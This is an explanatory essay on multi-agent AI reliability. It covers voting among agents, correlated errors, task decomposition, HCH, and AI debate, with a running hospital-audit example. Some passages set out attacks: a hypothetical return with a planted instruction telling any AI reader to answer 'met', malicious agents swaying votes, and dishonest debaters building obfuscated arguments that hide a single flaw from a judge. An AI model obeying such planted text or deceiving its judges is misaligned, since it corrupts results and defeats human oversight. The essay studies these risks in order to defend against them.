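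The proposed remedy draws three agents and lets them talk. Each agent proposes an action and then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals. If all three agents are benign, the action should be too. Two or more adversaries can win the vote, but the chance of drawing that many is about 3ε². Drawing a single adversary is more likely, with a probability of about 3ε. If the system then picked one of the three proposals at random, it would select the bad one a third of the time, for a total failure rate of about ε, which is no better than using one agent.

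So the gain depends on how well two benign agents can recognise a bad proposal. If it still wins with probability d, the failure rate is about

3εd + 3ε²

With ε = 1%, this is about 1% when d is one third, 0.18% when d is 5%, and 0.03% when d is zero. The last figure reflects the hoped-for fall from ε to the order of ε². Christiano considered that the best case and thought a reduction by some constant factor was more likely. In the best case, a vote of three at every node of Christiano's ten-level tree would cut the average number of failures per run from about 1,100 to 0.003.

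Ordinary redundant computing can assume that all working copies give the same answer. This assumption often fails for Christiano's agents because many questions have more than one good answer. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and every agent picks at random. If the agents with good answers can't agree on one, voting can't single out the bad answer, and the failure rate stays at 1%. The ministry's planning node has this problem because three good planners would phrase their 40 questions in three different ways.

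The agents' abilities also have to be roughly balanced. A malicious superintelligence could out-argue two friendly humans, or at least steer them towards whichever of their own proposals suited it better. The chance of drawing at least one adversary is about 3ε, so if one such agent can sway the result, voting could be riskier than not voting. Agents that spend time proposing, criticising and voting also have less time to think about the question.

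A series of decisions is harder still to vote on. Each agent's first action may make sense only as part of a long plan. If the group takes one agent's first action, only that agent knows how to continue, and the other two can't take over when it fails later. The three agents would have to agree on a plan as well as an action.

These costs mean that each vote lowers capability a little. Suppose a round of capability amplification multiplies the failure rate by 10, and a vote with d = 5% divides a small ε by about 6.7. The system then needs about six votes for every five rounds to keep the failure rate from growing. It makes progress only if five rounds add more capability than six votes remove. Christiano thought this quite plausible but not certain.

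### Von Neumann's unreliable components

In the 1950s John von Neumann asked how to build a reliable machine from components that sometimes fail. His answer was to carry each signal on several wires and keep restoring it with majority votes. The voting components can fail too. If three inputs are each wrong with probability η, independently, and the component that takes their majority gives the opposite output with probability ε, its output is wrong with probability

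η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If each voting component fails with probability ε = 1% and the inputs are wrong 10% of the time, one vote lowers the error rate to 3.7%, a second lowers it to 1.4%, and further votes bring it close to 1.03%. The error rate can't fall below 1%, because the last component itself fails 1% of the time. If ε is above one sixth, repeated votes push the error rate toward 50%.

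In *Odds Law*, Aksu (2026) applies the same question to groups of problem-solvers. For two-way choices and independent votes, the critical accuracy is one half. As voters are added, the chance of a wrong majority shrinks exponentially if accuracy is above one half, and the chance of a right majority shrinks exponentially if it is below.

A program that counts identical answers almost never fails, so von Neumann's floor hardly matters for the hospital lookups. It matters when a model counts them, for instance by deciding which free-text answers mean the same thing.

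### Voting on nodes or on whole runs

At ε = 0.1%, the tree of 1,023 required nodes succeeds only 36% of the time. Making every call three times takes 3,069 calls, but the benefit depends on where the system votes:

| Where the system votes | Task accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Nowhere (one run) | 36% |
| On three whole runs, when all wrong answers agree | 29% |
| On three whole runs, when no wrong answers agree | 44% |
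| At each node | 99.7% |
| At each node, when all copies share a tenth of the errors | 90% |

A vote at a node fails only if at least two of its three copies are wrong, which happens with probability 3ε² − 2ε³, or about three in a million. Two copies can make mistakes at different nodes without affecting the final answer. Voting on whole runs lacks this protection, because a single mistake anywhere makes a run's answer wrong, and 64% of runs contain one. If the root question has a yes-or-no answer, the wrong runs all agree and usually form the majority. Adding runs then lowers accuracy, and a vote among nine is right only 19% of the time.

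Wrong answers to open questions agree less often. If they never agree, two correct runs are enough to win the vote, and a vote among nine runs succeeds about 90% of the time. But nine runs take three times as many calls as voting at each node, and the vote still fails far more often.

The 99.7% figure assumes that the copies' errors are independent. If one node error in ten is a mistake that all copies make together, voting cannot correct it, so each node still fails about once in 10,000 calls and the tree succeeds about 90% of the time. A hundred votes per node would raise that only to 90.3%.

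*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more general model of shared errors, in which a shared failure changes every voter's error rate from p to r. It also compares ways of counting nine votes. If each voter is independently wrong 30% of the time, its formulas give a wrong result 9.9% of the time when one supervisor counts all nine votes, and 12.0% when three supervisors each count three votes and pass on only the majority. If the three supervisors pass on their counts instead, the rate is again 9.9%.

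### MAKER's million steps

In November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues put a vote at every node of a long chain. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, without an error. In earlier tests, reasoning models that had to write out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero as the number of disks increased.

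Each call in MAKER makes one move. Its prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not move it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. The call returns its move and the new position, and the next call receives both but none of the earlier reasoning.

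At each step, MAKER collects answers until one leads every other answer by k votes. To analyse this rule, Meyerson and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the right answer has probability p and all wrong votes go to a single rival. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and swap every vote. The swapped sequence ends with the rival k ahead, and its probability is lower by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ when p is above one half, because the original contains k more right votes than wrong ones. Therefore

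P(the right answer wins) = 1 / [1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]

and a task of s steps succeeds with probability

P(success) = [1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ

If each call is correct 99.9% of the time, making one call per step gives essentially no chance of completing a million steps. Sampling until one answer leads by two votes raises that chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%.

Solving for k gives the lead needed to reach a target success rate t, rounded up to a whole number:

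k = ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p)

Each vote moves the right answer's lead by 2p − 1 on average, so a lead of k takes about k / (2p − 1) votes. If MAKER keeps a share v of the answers and discards the rest, the expected number of calls is about

s × k / [v × (2p − 1)]

These are the values for the 20-disk puzzle with a target of 95%, if MAKER discards nothing:

| Accuracy of one call | Lead needed | Average calls per step |
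| --- | --- | --- |
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 4 | 4.1 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 42 | 210 |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. At 99.9% accuracy, a task a thousand times longer needs a lead of four votes instead of three. The calls for one step can run in parallel, so voting doesn't have to add much time.

The same analysis shows why each call should handle only one step. If each step is right with probability p, a call that handles m steps gets them all right with probability pᵐ, and two long answers that contain mistakes rarely match. At 99.9% accuracy per step, Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula implies that the total cost would be nearly twice as high with 1,000 steps per call as with one, and about 15,000 times as high with 10,000.

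### Choosing the model and discarding answers

Meyerson and colleagues used their tests of randomly chosen steps to pick a model and a value of k. The error rate per step barely changed as they added disks, and some small models without extended reasoning did about as well as more advanced ones. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, which had the lowest projected cost among the proprietary models. At its accuracy, they needed k = 3. An open model, gpt-oss-20B, would have been cheaper, but its hosting service was less reliable.

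MAKER discards answers that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. The error rate was around 0.1% for short answers but rose to about 10% for answers over roughly 700 tokens. In one long answer, the model treated disk 2 as movable even though disk 1 was on top of it. It therefore found three legal moves where the strategy allowed only one, and kept rechecking the rules until it reached the 2,048-token limit.

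In the full run, the first three rounds of votes settled most steps. The number of undecided steps then fell exponentially, as predicted, so the difficult steps added little to the cost. A simpler rule, under which the first answer to get three votes wins, would also have solved the puzzle.

### Steps where errors clustered

The formulas assume that every step has the same p. To check this, Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 sampled steps, and no step went wrong both times. This is weaker evidence of independence than it seems, because at roughly one error per 1,000 calls, each run had only about ten errors. The result is compatible with as many as a quarter of them recurring.

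The full run had enough steps to show that errors were not independent. If they had been, at most one or two steps should have had wrong answers in both of their first two votes. Many more did when a program repaired badly formatted answers and long answers counted as votes. Discarding both kinds of answer barely changed the average error rate. The main benefit was that fewer copies made the same mistake, which removed some of the excess.

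Step 10,241 needed 18 votes, far more than any other. The right move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. In both wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end. It mistook disk 14, at the bottom, for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. The two answers had the same move but different new positions, with disk 13 at the start of the list in one and at the end in the other. MAKER requires both the move and the position to match, so it counted these as different answers. The split probably helped the right answer win, since an answer needs a lead over each rival, not over all of them combined. Extra samples taken afterwards confirmed that the right answer's lead kept growing.

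The puzzle suits this method unusually well. Voting on steps can't correct a wrong plan, but here the prompt supplied the strategy, so no call had to plan. Each step had one right answer, so a program could compare votes exactly. Accuracy was also well above one half on nearly every step. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a few lines of code can also solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test whether model calls can carry out a long task.

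In another version, agents chose how to split the problem. Some agents proposed ways to break a multiplication into two simpler problems, others voted on the proposals, and the process repeated down to the smallest pieces. As k increased, accuracy reached 100% for multiplying two five-digit numbers and 95% for two six-digit numbers. This suggests that voting can also help agents choose how to split a problem, at least when the final answer is a single number that all good splits produce.

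### When most copies are wrong

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested voting on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of n pieces swap places on a one-dimensional board by sliding and jumping. Solving it takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The prompt again included the strategy, and each call made one move. The voting version used MAKER's rule with a lead of three votes. Their own method, LEAD, looks several moves ahead when votes disagree.

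| Model | Pieces per side | Moves | No voting | Voting | LEAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |

GPT-5.2 with voting solved the 16-piece puzzle nearly every time but never solved the 15-piece puzzle, so length can't explain these results. With 15 pieces, it made almost no errors on most steps but was wrong more than half the time on a few "hard steps". Extra votes make failure more likely on such a step if the wrong votes agree. When each vote has a 40% chance of being right, requiring a three-vote lead gives the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a ten-vote lead gives it only 1.7% of the time.

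An average error rate hides this problem. Suppose 254 of 255 steps are perfect and the remaining one is wrong 60% of the time. The average error rate is 0.24%, and MAKER's formula with k = 3 predicts almost certain success, but the real success rate is 23%. Calibration on randomly chosen steps will also miss a hard step if the sample doesn't include it, so a large sample with high average accuracy does not rule out a chain that nearly always fails.

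LEAD samples several independent answers to a step and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they disagree, it samples predictions of the next eight moves, starting from both the current position and the one before it. A prediction that starts earlier must repeat the move already made. Each prediction counts as one vote for the current move, and voting stops when one move leads by three. Looking ahead can expose a bad move through the contradictions it leads to. GPT-5.2 was also much more accurate on the later moves of a prediction when its first move was right, which helps if the prediction starts from an easier position.

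Predicting eight moves provides the extra context, but it made o4-mini slightly less accurate on easy steps. LEAD also can't catch a wrong move that all the first answers agree on. A mixture of models might catch it, since Pushkin and Abbé found that different models had trouble with largely different steps.

A separate check can also help where voting can't. In Aksu's analysis, a check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the ratio of its chance of accepting a right answer to its chance of accepting a wrong one. The judge that passes 99% of correct outputs and catches 90% of errors has a ratio of 9.9. On a step with 40% accuracy, it raises the accuracy of accepted answers to about 87% if its mistakes are independent of the node's.

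### Copies that make the same mistake

Several samples from one model can be independent on any given step and still tend to fail together across steps, because some steps are much harder than others. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) shows this with Fermi estimates, which are rough guesses at quantities. The errors of two samples from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, but almost no correlation remained once the researchers subtracted the average error for each question and run.

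The adjustment for correlated steps from one run also applies to votes. If m votes have an error correlation of ρ, they count as about m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent votes. With ρ = 0.906, 30 samples count as about 1.1 independent votes. Using different models lowered the correlation to 0.591, but by this formula even an unlimited number of such models would count as only about 1.7 independent votes.

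This estimate was designed for averages and can be too optimistic about votes on rare errors. In the tree where copies share a tenth of their errors, the correlation is about 0.1, so by this estimate three votes are worth 2.5 independent ones. But a wrong majority is about 34 times as likely as it would be with independent errors, because nearly all the failures that remain after voting are shared errors. Measuring how often all copies are wrong together is more useful for a reliable node.

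Other experiments also found strong dependence between votes. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) used models to predict how people would vote, and Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99% of voters. For the worst-served groups, five runs were no more accurate than one. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine model judges from seven families was equivalent to about two independent votes. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, found that giving each copy a different problem-solving strategy did not fix the dependence, and that the accuracy of a single attempt mattered more than the variety of strategies.

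A majority vote can do worse than one of its members. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. The majority was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so on about 14% of them the majority missed a right answer that some model had given.

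If the ministry thinks that wrongly clearing a hospital is worse than wrongly criticising one, it might accept "met" only when seven of nine calls agree. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that errors shared between calls can also change the best threshold. Its model, fitted to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks, predicted losses on questions outside the fitted data.

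Claims that voting makes a system very reliable often assume that the models' errors are independent. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, describe a product of their company, Lyzr, that splits tasks into small actions and has several models vote on each. They report 3.4 errors per million actions from models that are each wrong 5% of the time, using up to 13 votes. But they also put the error correlation between model families at about 0.08, and with that correlation their own bound allows a failure rate of 0.4%, or 4,000 per million.

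Patel and colleagues calculate that the system could tolerate a correlation of 0.99, but an algebra mistake makes their formula give one minus the correct value. For 13 votes, the bound guarantees the target only if the correlation is below about 0.00005. The bound is only an upper limit, so the system may do better. By the usual rule for rare failures, showing that would take nearly 900,000 independently labelled actions without an error.

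### Voting on the running sum

Sampling more answers is also a poor substitute for reasoning on some tasks. Sinha and colleagues tested majority voting on their running-sum task with Gemma3 12B, which answered without writing out its reasoning. At each turn, they sampled enough answers to match the token count of one answer with written reasoning. Voting improved results only slightly. A larger model without voting did better, and written reasoning helped much more.

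Shared errors may explain part of this. If the model can't reliably add the numbers in a single step, its samples may all tend towards the same wrong total. The samples also share a conversation history, so a mistake that wins one vote becomes part of the input to every sample at the next turn. In MAKER, by contrast, each call receives only the current position and the last move. Sinha and colleagues did not test which of these causes mattered. They note that voting has been much more competitive with longer reasoning on mathematics and common-sense questions.

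*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), a theoretical paper, makes a similar distinction. It treats MAKER's votes as random redundancy and finds that they fit its account of how checks between agents keep errors from building up. Its main model does not cover debates between agents, because a message in a debate can be persuasive and confident but wrong.

### Inputs on which every copy fails

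Suppose the return from hospital 17 contains an instruction for any AI system reading it to answer "met". If one lookup call obeys, its copies probably will too, and the vote will be unanimous for "met". Christiano treated this as a separate problem from reliability amplification, where ε, the chance of drawing a bad agent, does not depend on the input. An *attack* is an input that makes an otherwise cooperative agent stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the group, and the same attack works on every copy that reads it. *Security amplification* means combining agents into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them.

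Christiano proposed splitting questions until no agent sees one complicated enough to contain an attack. Suppose the simplest attack on one agent has complexity kᴬ and all simpler questions are safe. Suppose also that people can split every question above some lower complexity k⁰ into strictly simpler ones. A group of agents can then break an attack of complexity kᴬ into harmless pieces, so the simplest attack on the group must be more complex than kᴬ. Building groups out of these groups would raise the minimum complexity of an attack again.

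This needs a definition of complexity under which subquestions are simpler than the questions they come from. Christiano imagined a process that generates random questions, and defined a question's complexity as minus the logarithm of its probability. Half the time, the process generates another question and picks one of its subquestions. "When did this event happen?" could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression, the effects of the Spanish flu, or many other topics, so it is more probable, and therefore simpler, than any of those questions. If each question has 16 subquestions, a subquestion has to leave out about five bits of information about its parent to count as simpler. Christiano was sure that this definition was not ultimately right, but hoped that a better one would work similarly.

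Researchers could test the simplest questions by brute force. Christiano estimated that ten people could check about two million random questions a year, and that with a more selective search it would be feasible to test whether 100 million contained an attack. He thought it was reasonable to rely on 100 million questions being safe, but not 10³⁰.

For hospital 17, one node could copy the percentage from the return and pass on only the digits, and a second node could compare that number with 95%. Only the first node would receive the hostile sentence. It could still copy the wrong number, so the split limits what an attack can do but doesn't prevent one.

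Splitting this finely also loses abilities that depend on seeing the whole. If no agent may read an entire French sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough splitting the group may have only a dictionary and no agent that knows French. The group can also be unsafe even if every node is safe. One node might work out what the user values and another might search for the action that best serves those values. Each step looks harmless, but together the agents could end up pursuing a mistaken idea of the user's values without any of them intending to.

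## Failures caused by the decomposition itself

Voting at a node helps only if the node is given the right question. If the ministry's planner writes 40 slightly wrong questions, all nine copies of each lookup may agree on the correct answer to the question they were given, and the list will still be wrong. An engineer who tested only the lookups would then measure a node failure rate of zero.

### Right parts, wrong whole

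The simplest case is a missing subquestion. One of the 40 hospitals opened in spring, but the planner uses last year's register. It writes 39 questions and gets correct answers to all of them, but the list omits the new hospital. No lookup could have caught the omission, because none received that hospital's return.

The split can also change the question. Suppose the planner creates a subtask for each hospital to check whether the average wait was under four hours. At one hospital, nine patients in ten waited one hour and the rest waited ten hours. The average is 1.9 hours, so the lookup correctly returns "yes", but the hospital missed its target because only 90% of patients saw a doctor within four hours.

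Sometimes the question is right but the node lacks the context to answer it. Under the ministry's rule, patients who give up and leave count as late. The planner has this rule but omits it from the lookup instructions. One return shows that 960 of the 1,000 patients who saw a doctor did so within four hours, and that another 30 left without seeing one. The lookup calculates 96% and answers "met". With those 30 counted as late, the figure is 960 out of 1,030, or 93%, so the hospital missed the target.

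The answers to the subtasks may also not contain enough information to answer the original question. Suppose the ministry asks whether the region as a whole saw 95% of patients in time, and the system again collects 40 answers of "met" or "missed". Thirty-nine hospitals treat 1,000 patients each and see 96% of them in time. The fortieth treats 10,000 and misses the target. If it sees 94% of its patients in time, the regional figure is 95.6%, but if it sees 85%, the regional figure is 93.8%. The 40 answers are the same in both cases, so no combining node can be right in both. The lookups would have to report numbers of patients instead.

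In all these examples, every lookup correctly answered the question it received, so none of the failures counts towards the lookups' ε.

### Splitting, solving and recombining errors

The ministry can estimate how much each stage contributes to failures by replacing one kind of node at a time with a correct one and measuring how much task accuracy rises. It needs past months for which it knows the right list, and a definition of "correct" for each stage. A correct planner writes subquestions whose right answers determine the right answer to the main question. Correct lookups give right answers to the questions the planner wrote, even if those are the wrong questions. A correct combining node gives the best answer possible from the lookups' answers.

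Suppose the planner fails in 10% of months, at least one lookup fails in 20%, and the combining node fails in 5%, with the three stages failing independently. The list is right only when all three stages work, so it is right in 68.4% of months.

| Stage | Months in which it fails | Gain from correcting it alone | Average gain over all orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Splitting | 10% | 7.6 points | 8.8 points |
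| Solving | 20% | 17.1 points | 18.5 points |
| Recombining | 5% | 3.6 points | 4.3 points |
| Total | | 28.3 points | 31.6 points |

Correcting each stage on its own accounts for only 28.3 of the 31.6 points of failure. In the remaining months at least two stages failed, so correcting only one doesn't fix the list. To include those months, the ministry can correct the stages one after another until all three are correct. The gain from each then depends on the order. Correcting the planner adds 7.6 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes last. The last column gives each stage's average gain over the six possible orders, which game theorists call the Shapley value.

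Correcting a node can also make the result worse. If the planner wrongly requests average waits and the lookup mistakenly returns the 95% target, the list gets the right entry. A correct lookup would return average waits, and the entry would be wrong. A negative gain therefore suggests that errors in two stages have been cancelling out.

A planner can avoid all splitting errors by passing the whole question down unchanged, because a correct answer to the subquestion also answers the original question. All failures then occur in the solving stage. A low splitting error rate is therefore useful only if other nodes can answer the subquestions.

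### What splitting costs in experiments

Most experiments measure only the total effect of splitting. The 2023 comparison by Radhakrishnan and colleagues comes closest to separating the effects of each stage. Its hybrid method, which kept all the subquestions in one context, was almost as accurate as chain of thought. Writing subquestions therefore reduced accuracy very little, and most of the four-point loss with separate contexts came from isolating the subquestions. The model had sometimes written subquestions that made no sense without the original question, so Radhakrishnan and colleagues adjusted the examples in their prompts to prevent this.

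The results also depended on the kind of question:

| Questions | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Separate contexts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facts that need several lookups (HotpotQA) | 77.0% | 87.3% | 83.0% |
| Questions with unstated steps (StrategyQA) | 79.0% | 87.0% | 83.0% |
| Elementary science (OpenbookQA) | 88.0% | 91.0% | 85.7% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 74.7% | 78.7% | 75.3% |

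Splitting the question beat answering it directly by four to six points on the first two sets, which suit splitting. It did slightly worse on elementary science, though with 300 questions per set that difference could be chance. Cutting the written reasoning short affected the final answer about twice as much with separate contexts as with chain of thought, which also suggests that the model relied more on its written reasoning when the contexts were separate. Isolating each subquestion makes the model harder to mislead because it removes misleading hints, but it also removes useful context, which probably lowers accuracy.

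Those results are dated, but newer comparisons of single agents and teams show a similar loss. Kim and colleagues point out that a team has to compress information into messages, while a single agent keeps everything in one context. From 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures, they derived a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks.

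Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested that rule on simulated customer service, using a newer version of the τ-bench tasks and six smaller models. In each team, one agent planned and talked to the customer, a second had sole access to the database, and a third advised on company policy. The team shared a token budget based on what a single agent had used. The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and task set that passed the validity checks, and tied in the other. The average loss in the main analysis was 28 points, with a 95% interval of 12 to 44. In two cases where the rule predicted a gain, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower than the single agent. Without a budget limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

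Missing context may explain much of this. The planning agent never saw the specifications of the database tools, and the database agent deviated from about three-quarters of the planning agent's orders to change records. Some of these deviations may have been harmless repairs, because only the database agent knew what each tool required. Yang and Shi built a corrected version but did not run it on the full set of tasks, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from the missing specifications. The result is therefore evidence against this particular design more than against splitting in general. The tie also depended on which model played the customer, and using a different one turned it into a 10-point gain for the team.

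Yang and Shi cite a theoretical argument by Tran and Kiela that, with a fixed reasoning budget, a single agent that used its context perfectly would be at least as efficient as any team. In Tran and Kiela's experiments, the single agent was best or tied at every budget except the smallest. But real models do not use long contexts perfectly, so splitting a task may still help when its parts are separate. Kim and colleagues found a large gain for centralised teams on financial analysis tasks, which are probably an example.

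### Does a good tree exist, and can the nodes find it?

In an AI debate, two systems argue about a question in front of a human judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training systems this way in *AI safety via debate*. They showed that debate with perfect play could answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. The judge needs only a little time, because the debaters choose which small part of the argument to examine.

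In a simplified version, the first debater gives an answer and supports it with a few statements, one of which is that the others together imply the answer. The second debater picks one statement to challenge. The first debater then either supports that statement in the same way or stops and lets the judge try to verify it. The first debater wins only if the judge can confidently verify it. A debate therefore follows one path through a tree of statements, from the answer to a leaf.

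The factored cognition hypothesis for debate, which must hold for debate to work on every question, is that each right answer has a tree of subquestions and answers whose leaves the judge can verify. The hypothesis for HCH, Christiano's tree of people consulting copies of themselves, is stronger. HCH must return the right answer, so the people in it must also find a good way to split the question without already knowing the answer.

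The proof that there are infinitely many primes illustrates the difference. A debater who knows the proof can reduce it to one claim, that given any finite set of primes, one can construct a prime outside it. Anyone can then examine the construction. But few people who have not seen the proof would think to ask whether such a construction exists.

A node may be very unlikely to find a good split even when one exists. If a question has 10,000 possible splits, only one works, and a node examines 100 at random, it finds the good one 1% of the time. Defenders of HCH reply that a tree with 10³⁰ nodes could try every split. As with any large search, the tree would also need a check that almost never accepts a bad split.

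In terms of the three stages, the debate hypothesis requires that there is a split that has no splitting error and whose parts a judge can check. The HCH hypothesis also requires the splitting nodes to find such a split reliably.

### Context that a node does not know it lacks

Critics of HCH doubt that its nodes can split tasks well, because a node that lacks context often cannot tell what it is missing. Someone who knows too little to tell an expert from a convincing fraud also knows too little to choose a person who can, so delegating the choice only moves the problem to another node. Watching the tree at work does not help either, since an observer who does not know the right questions will not notice that nobody has asked them. Critics see the same failure in large organisations, where well-meaning staff misunderstand the goal and solve the wrong problem.

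Defenders of HCH answer that the top node could pass the whole question to several teams, which would try different approaches and criticise each other's work, instead of splitting it straight away. Each node could have a link back to the question above it and use it to ask for context. HCH is an ideal that does not have to be efficient, so it could devote more than 99% of its effort to such checks. A careful node could also admit that it doesn't know, so that a bad split would lead to an unhelpful answer more often than a wrong one.

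These measures work best when the missing context causes a visible problem. If a lookup should return a percentage but finds minutes, the mismatch is a reason to ask a follow-up question, whereas a calculated result of 96% gives no reason to ask about patients who left. Separate planners can help with such invisible gaps but, as with voting, not if they all make the same mistake, for instance because they use the same outdated register. The reply is also less convincing for trained systems than for HCH itself, because trained systems can't spend nearly all their effort on checks.

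In a relay experiment in late 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked on mathematical programming puzzles in ten-minute shifts, which left them very little time to absorb context. Each passed notes and code to another programmer who had not seen the earlier work. A programmer working alone would have needed an estimated 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The relay teams spent a total of 48 hours on 40 puzzles and solved four. Even at the upper estimate of 90 minutes each, 48 hours of solo work would have been enough to solve 32.

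The longest relay passed through 41 people. A mistake in one line of its code remained until the end because nobody could understand enough in ten minutes to find it. One participant recalled that some shifts began with ten pages of notes and no clear next step. Participants made the most progress when someone earlier had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Sometimes no such job existed, since finding a bug often requires understanding both the problem and the code.

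The comparison with solo work is rough because the organisers did not run a solo group, the players had little practice, and many puzzles got only a few shifts. A relay is a chain of handovers, so the experiment did not test whether people can divide a problem into a good tree of subproblems. It is better evidence of how much short shifts hurt performance than of whether factored cognition can work.

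### Obfuscated arguments

Two debaters may both know that an argument is wrong but be unable to find the mistake, in which case it is called an *obfuscated argument*. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update* (2020) after running debates between people on physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal flaw in one of its steps. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was false but could put only a small probability on each step being the flaw.

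Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but finding its factors is far too hard. A dishonest debater can claim that it is prime and split this into two claims, that it has no factor between 1 and some number X, and that it has none from X upwards except itself. At least one of these is false, but an opponent who could always identify a false one could factor the number. If the debater keeps dividing the ranges, almost every leaf claim will be true.

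Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would fool a judge, because the argument looks so unlike an honest one. But they also give a general construction for any false claim F. Take a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and argue for F from two parts:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Together these prove F. Since F is false, exactly one part must be false, namely the second if A is true and the first if A is false. To split either part further, call it P and take a new statement B. The debater now argues for P from two smaller parts:

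1. If B is true, then P is true.
2. If that implication holds, then P is true.

A debater can split a claim P into two claims, "if B, then P" and "if not B, then P", where B is another statement. If P is true, both claims are true. If P is false, exactly one is false, the first if B is true and the second if B is false. The debater can split each claim again in the same way, using a new statement each time. After ten levels, the argument has 1,024 leaves, and if P is false, exactly one of them is false.

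Every combining step in this tree is valid and 1,023 of its 1,024 leaves (99.9%) are true, but the root is always false. If leaves failed independently at the same rate, all 1,024 would be true 37% of the time. A judge who checked 100 leaves at random would have about a 10% chance of finding the false one, and would have to check 973 for a 95% chance. A low failure rate at the nodes therefore does not show that the root is likely to be true if someone chose the split to hide an error.

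A judge who rejected every long argument with no visible flaw would also reject some honest ones. Some of Barnes and Christiano's honest physics arguments already had around 30 nodes with less than half of the tree written out. To favour the honest side at a leaf, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, far more than the judges in Ought's film-review experiment could have justified. A dishonest opponent can always reply that such a long argument must have a flaw somewhere. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we may be able to trust only arguments that are small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws would not matter.

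One suggested remedy is to debate whether the argument looks suspicious. Barnes answered that an expert's suspicion may come from having solved many similar problems, and that such suspicion is hard to justify to a judge step by step. It is less clear how often the problem would arise in practice. The researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in their physics arguments.

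In a comment on the post, Barnes described a similar weakness in iterated amplification, where a split includes questions the model does not know how to answer. One can't always distinguish such a split from a good one without unpacking the whole tree. Under the three-stage accounting, the split may contain no error, and the failure appears only when a node deep in the tree has to answer an impossible question.

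### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules of debate so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. A *prover* answers the question and splits its claim into subclaims. An *estimator* gives a probability for each subclaim. The prover then chooses a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong and predicts whether that probability is too high or too low. The debate continues from that subclaim until it reaches a leaf, which a human judges. At each level, the prover's reward depends on the size of the estimator's error and on whether the prover predicted its direction correctly.

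Suppose a false argument has ten subclaims, one is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, on which the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw in the same way at the next level, the error shrinks to one percentage point. So the prover gets very little reward from an argument whose flaw it can't find.

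An honest prover faces the opposite problem, because the estimator can give a true claim a low probability and justify this with slightly low probabilities for many subclaims. Each of those errors may be too small to earn the prover much reward. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require splits to be *ρ-stable*, which means that whenever each subanswer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the answer above it has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong, however the errors depend on each other. If there is a large error about the main claim, there must then be a fairly large error about at least one subclaim.

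By the union bound, ρ never has to be larger than the number of parts. It is often much smaller, depending on the question and the facts. These are the smallest possible values for questions about the 40 hospitals:

| Question | Hospitals that met the target | Smallest ρ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did all of them meet it? | 40 | 40 |
| Did more than half meet it? | 21 | 21 |
| Did more than half meet it? | 30 | 3 |
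| Did any meet it? | 30 | 1 |

In the third row, ten of the 30 "met" answers have to be wrong to change the result. If ten answers, chosen at random each time, are wrong, each answer is wrong a third of the time and the result is wrong every time, so ρ is 3. In the first row, one wrong answer is enough to change the result.

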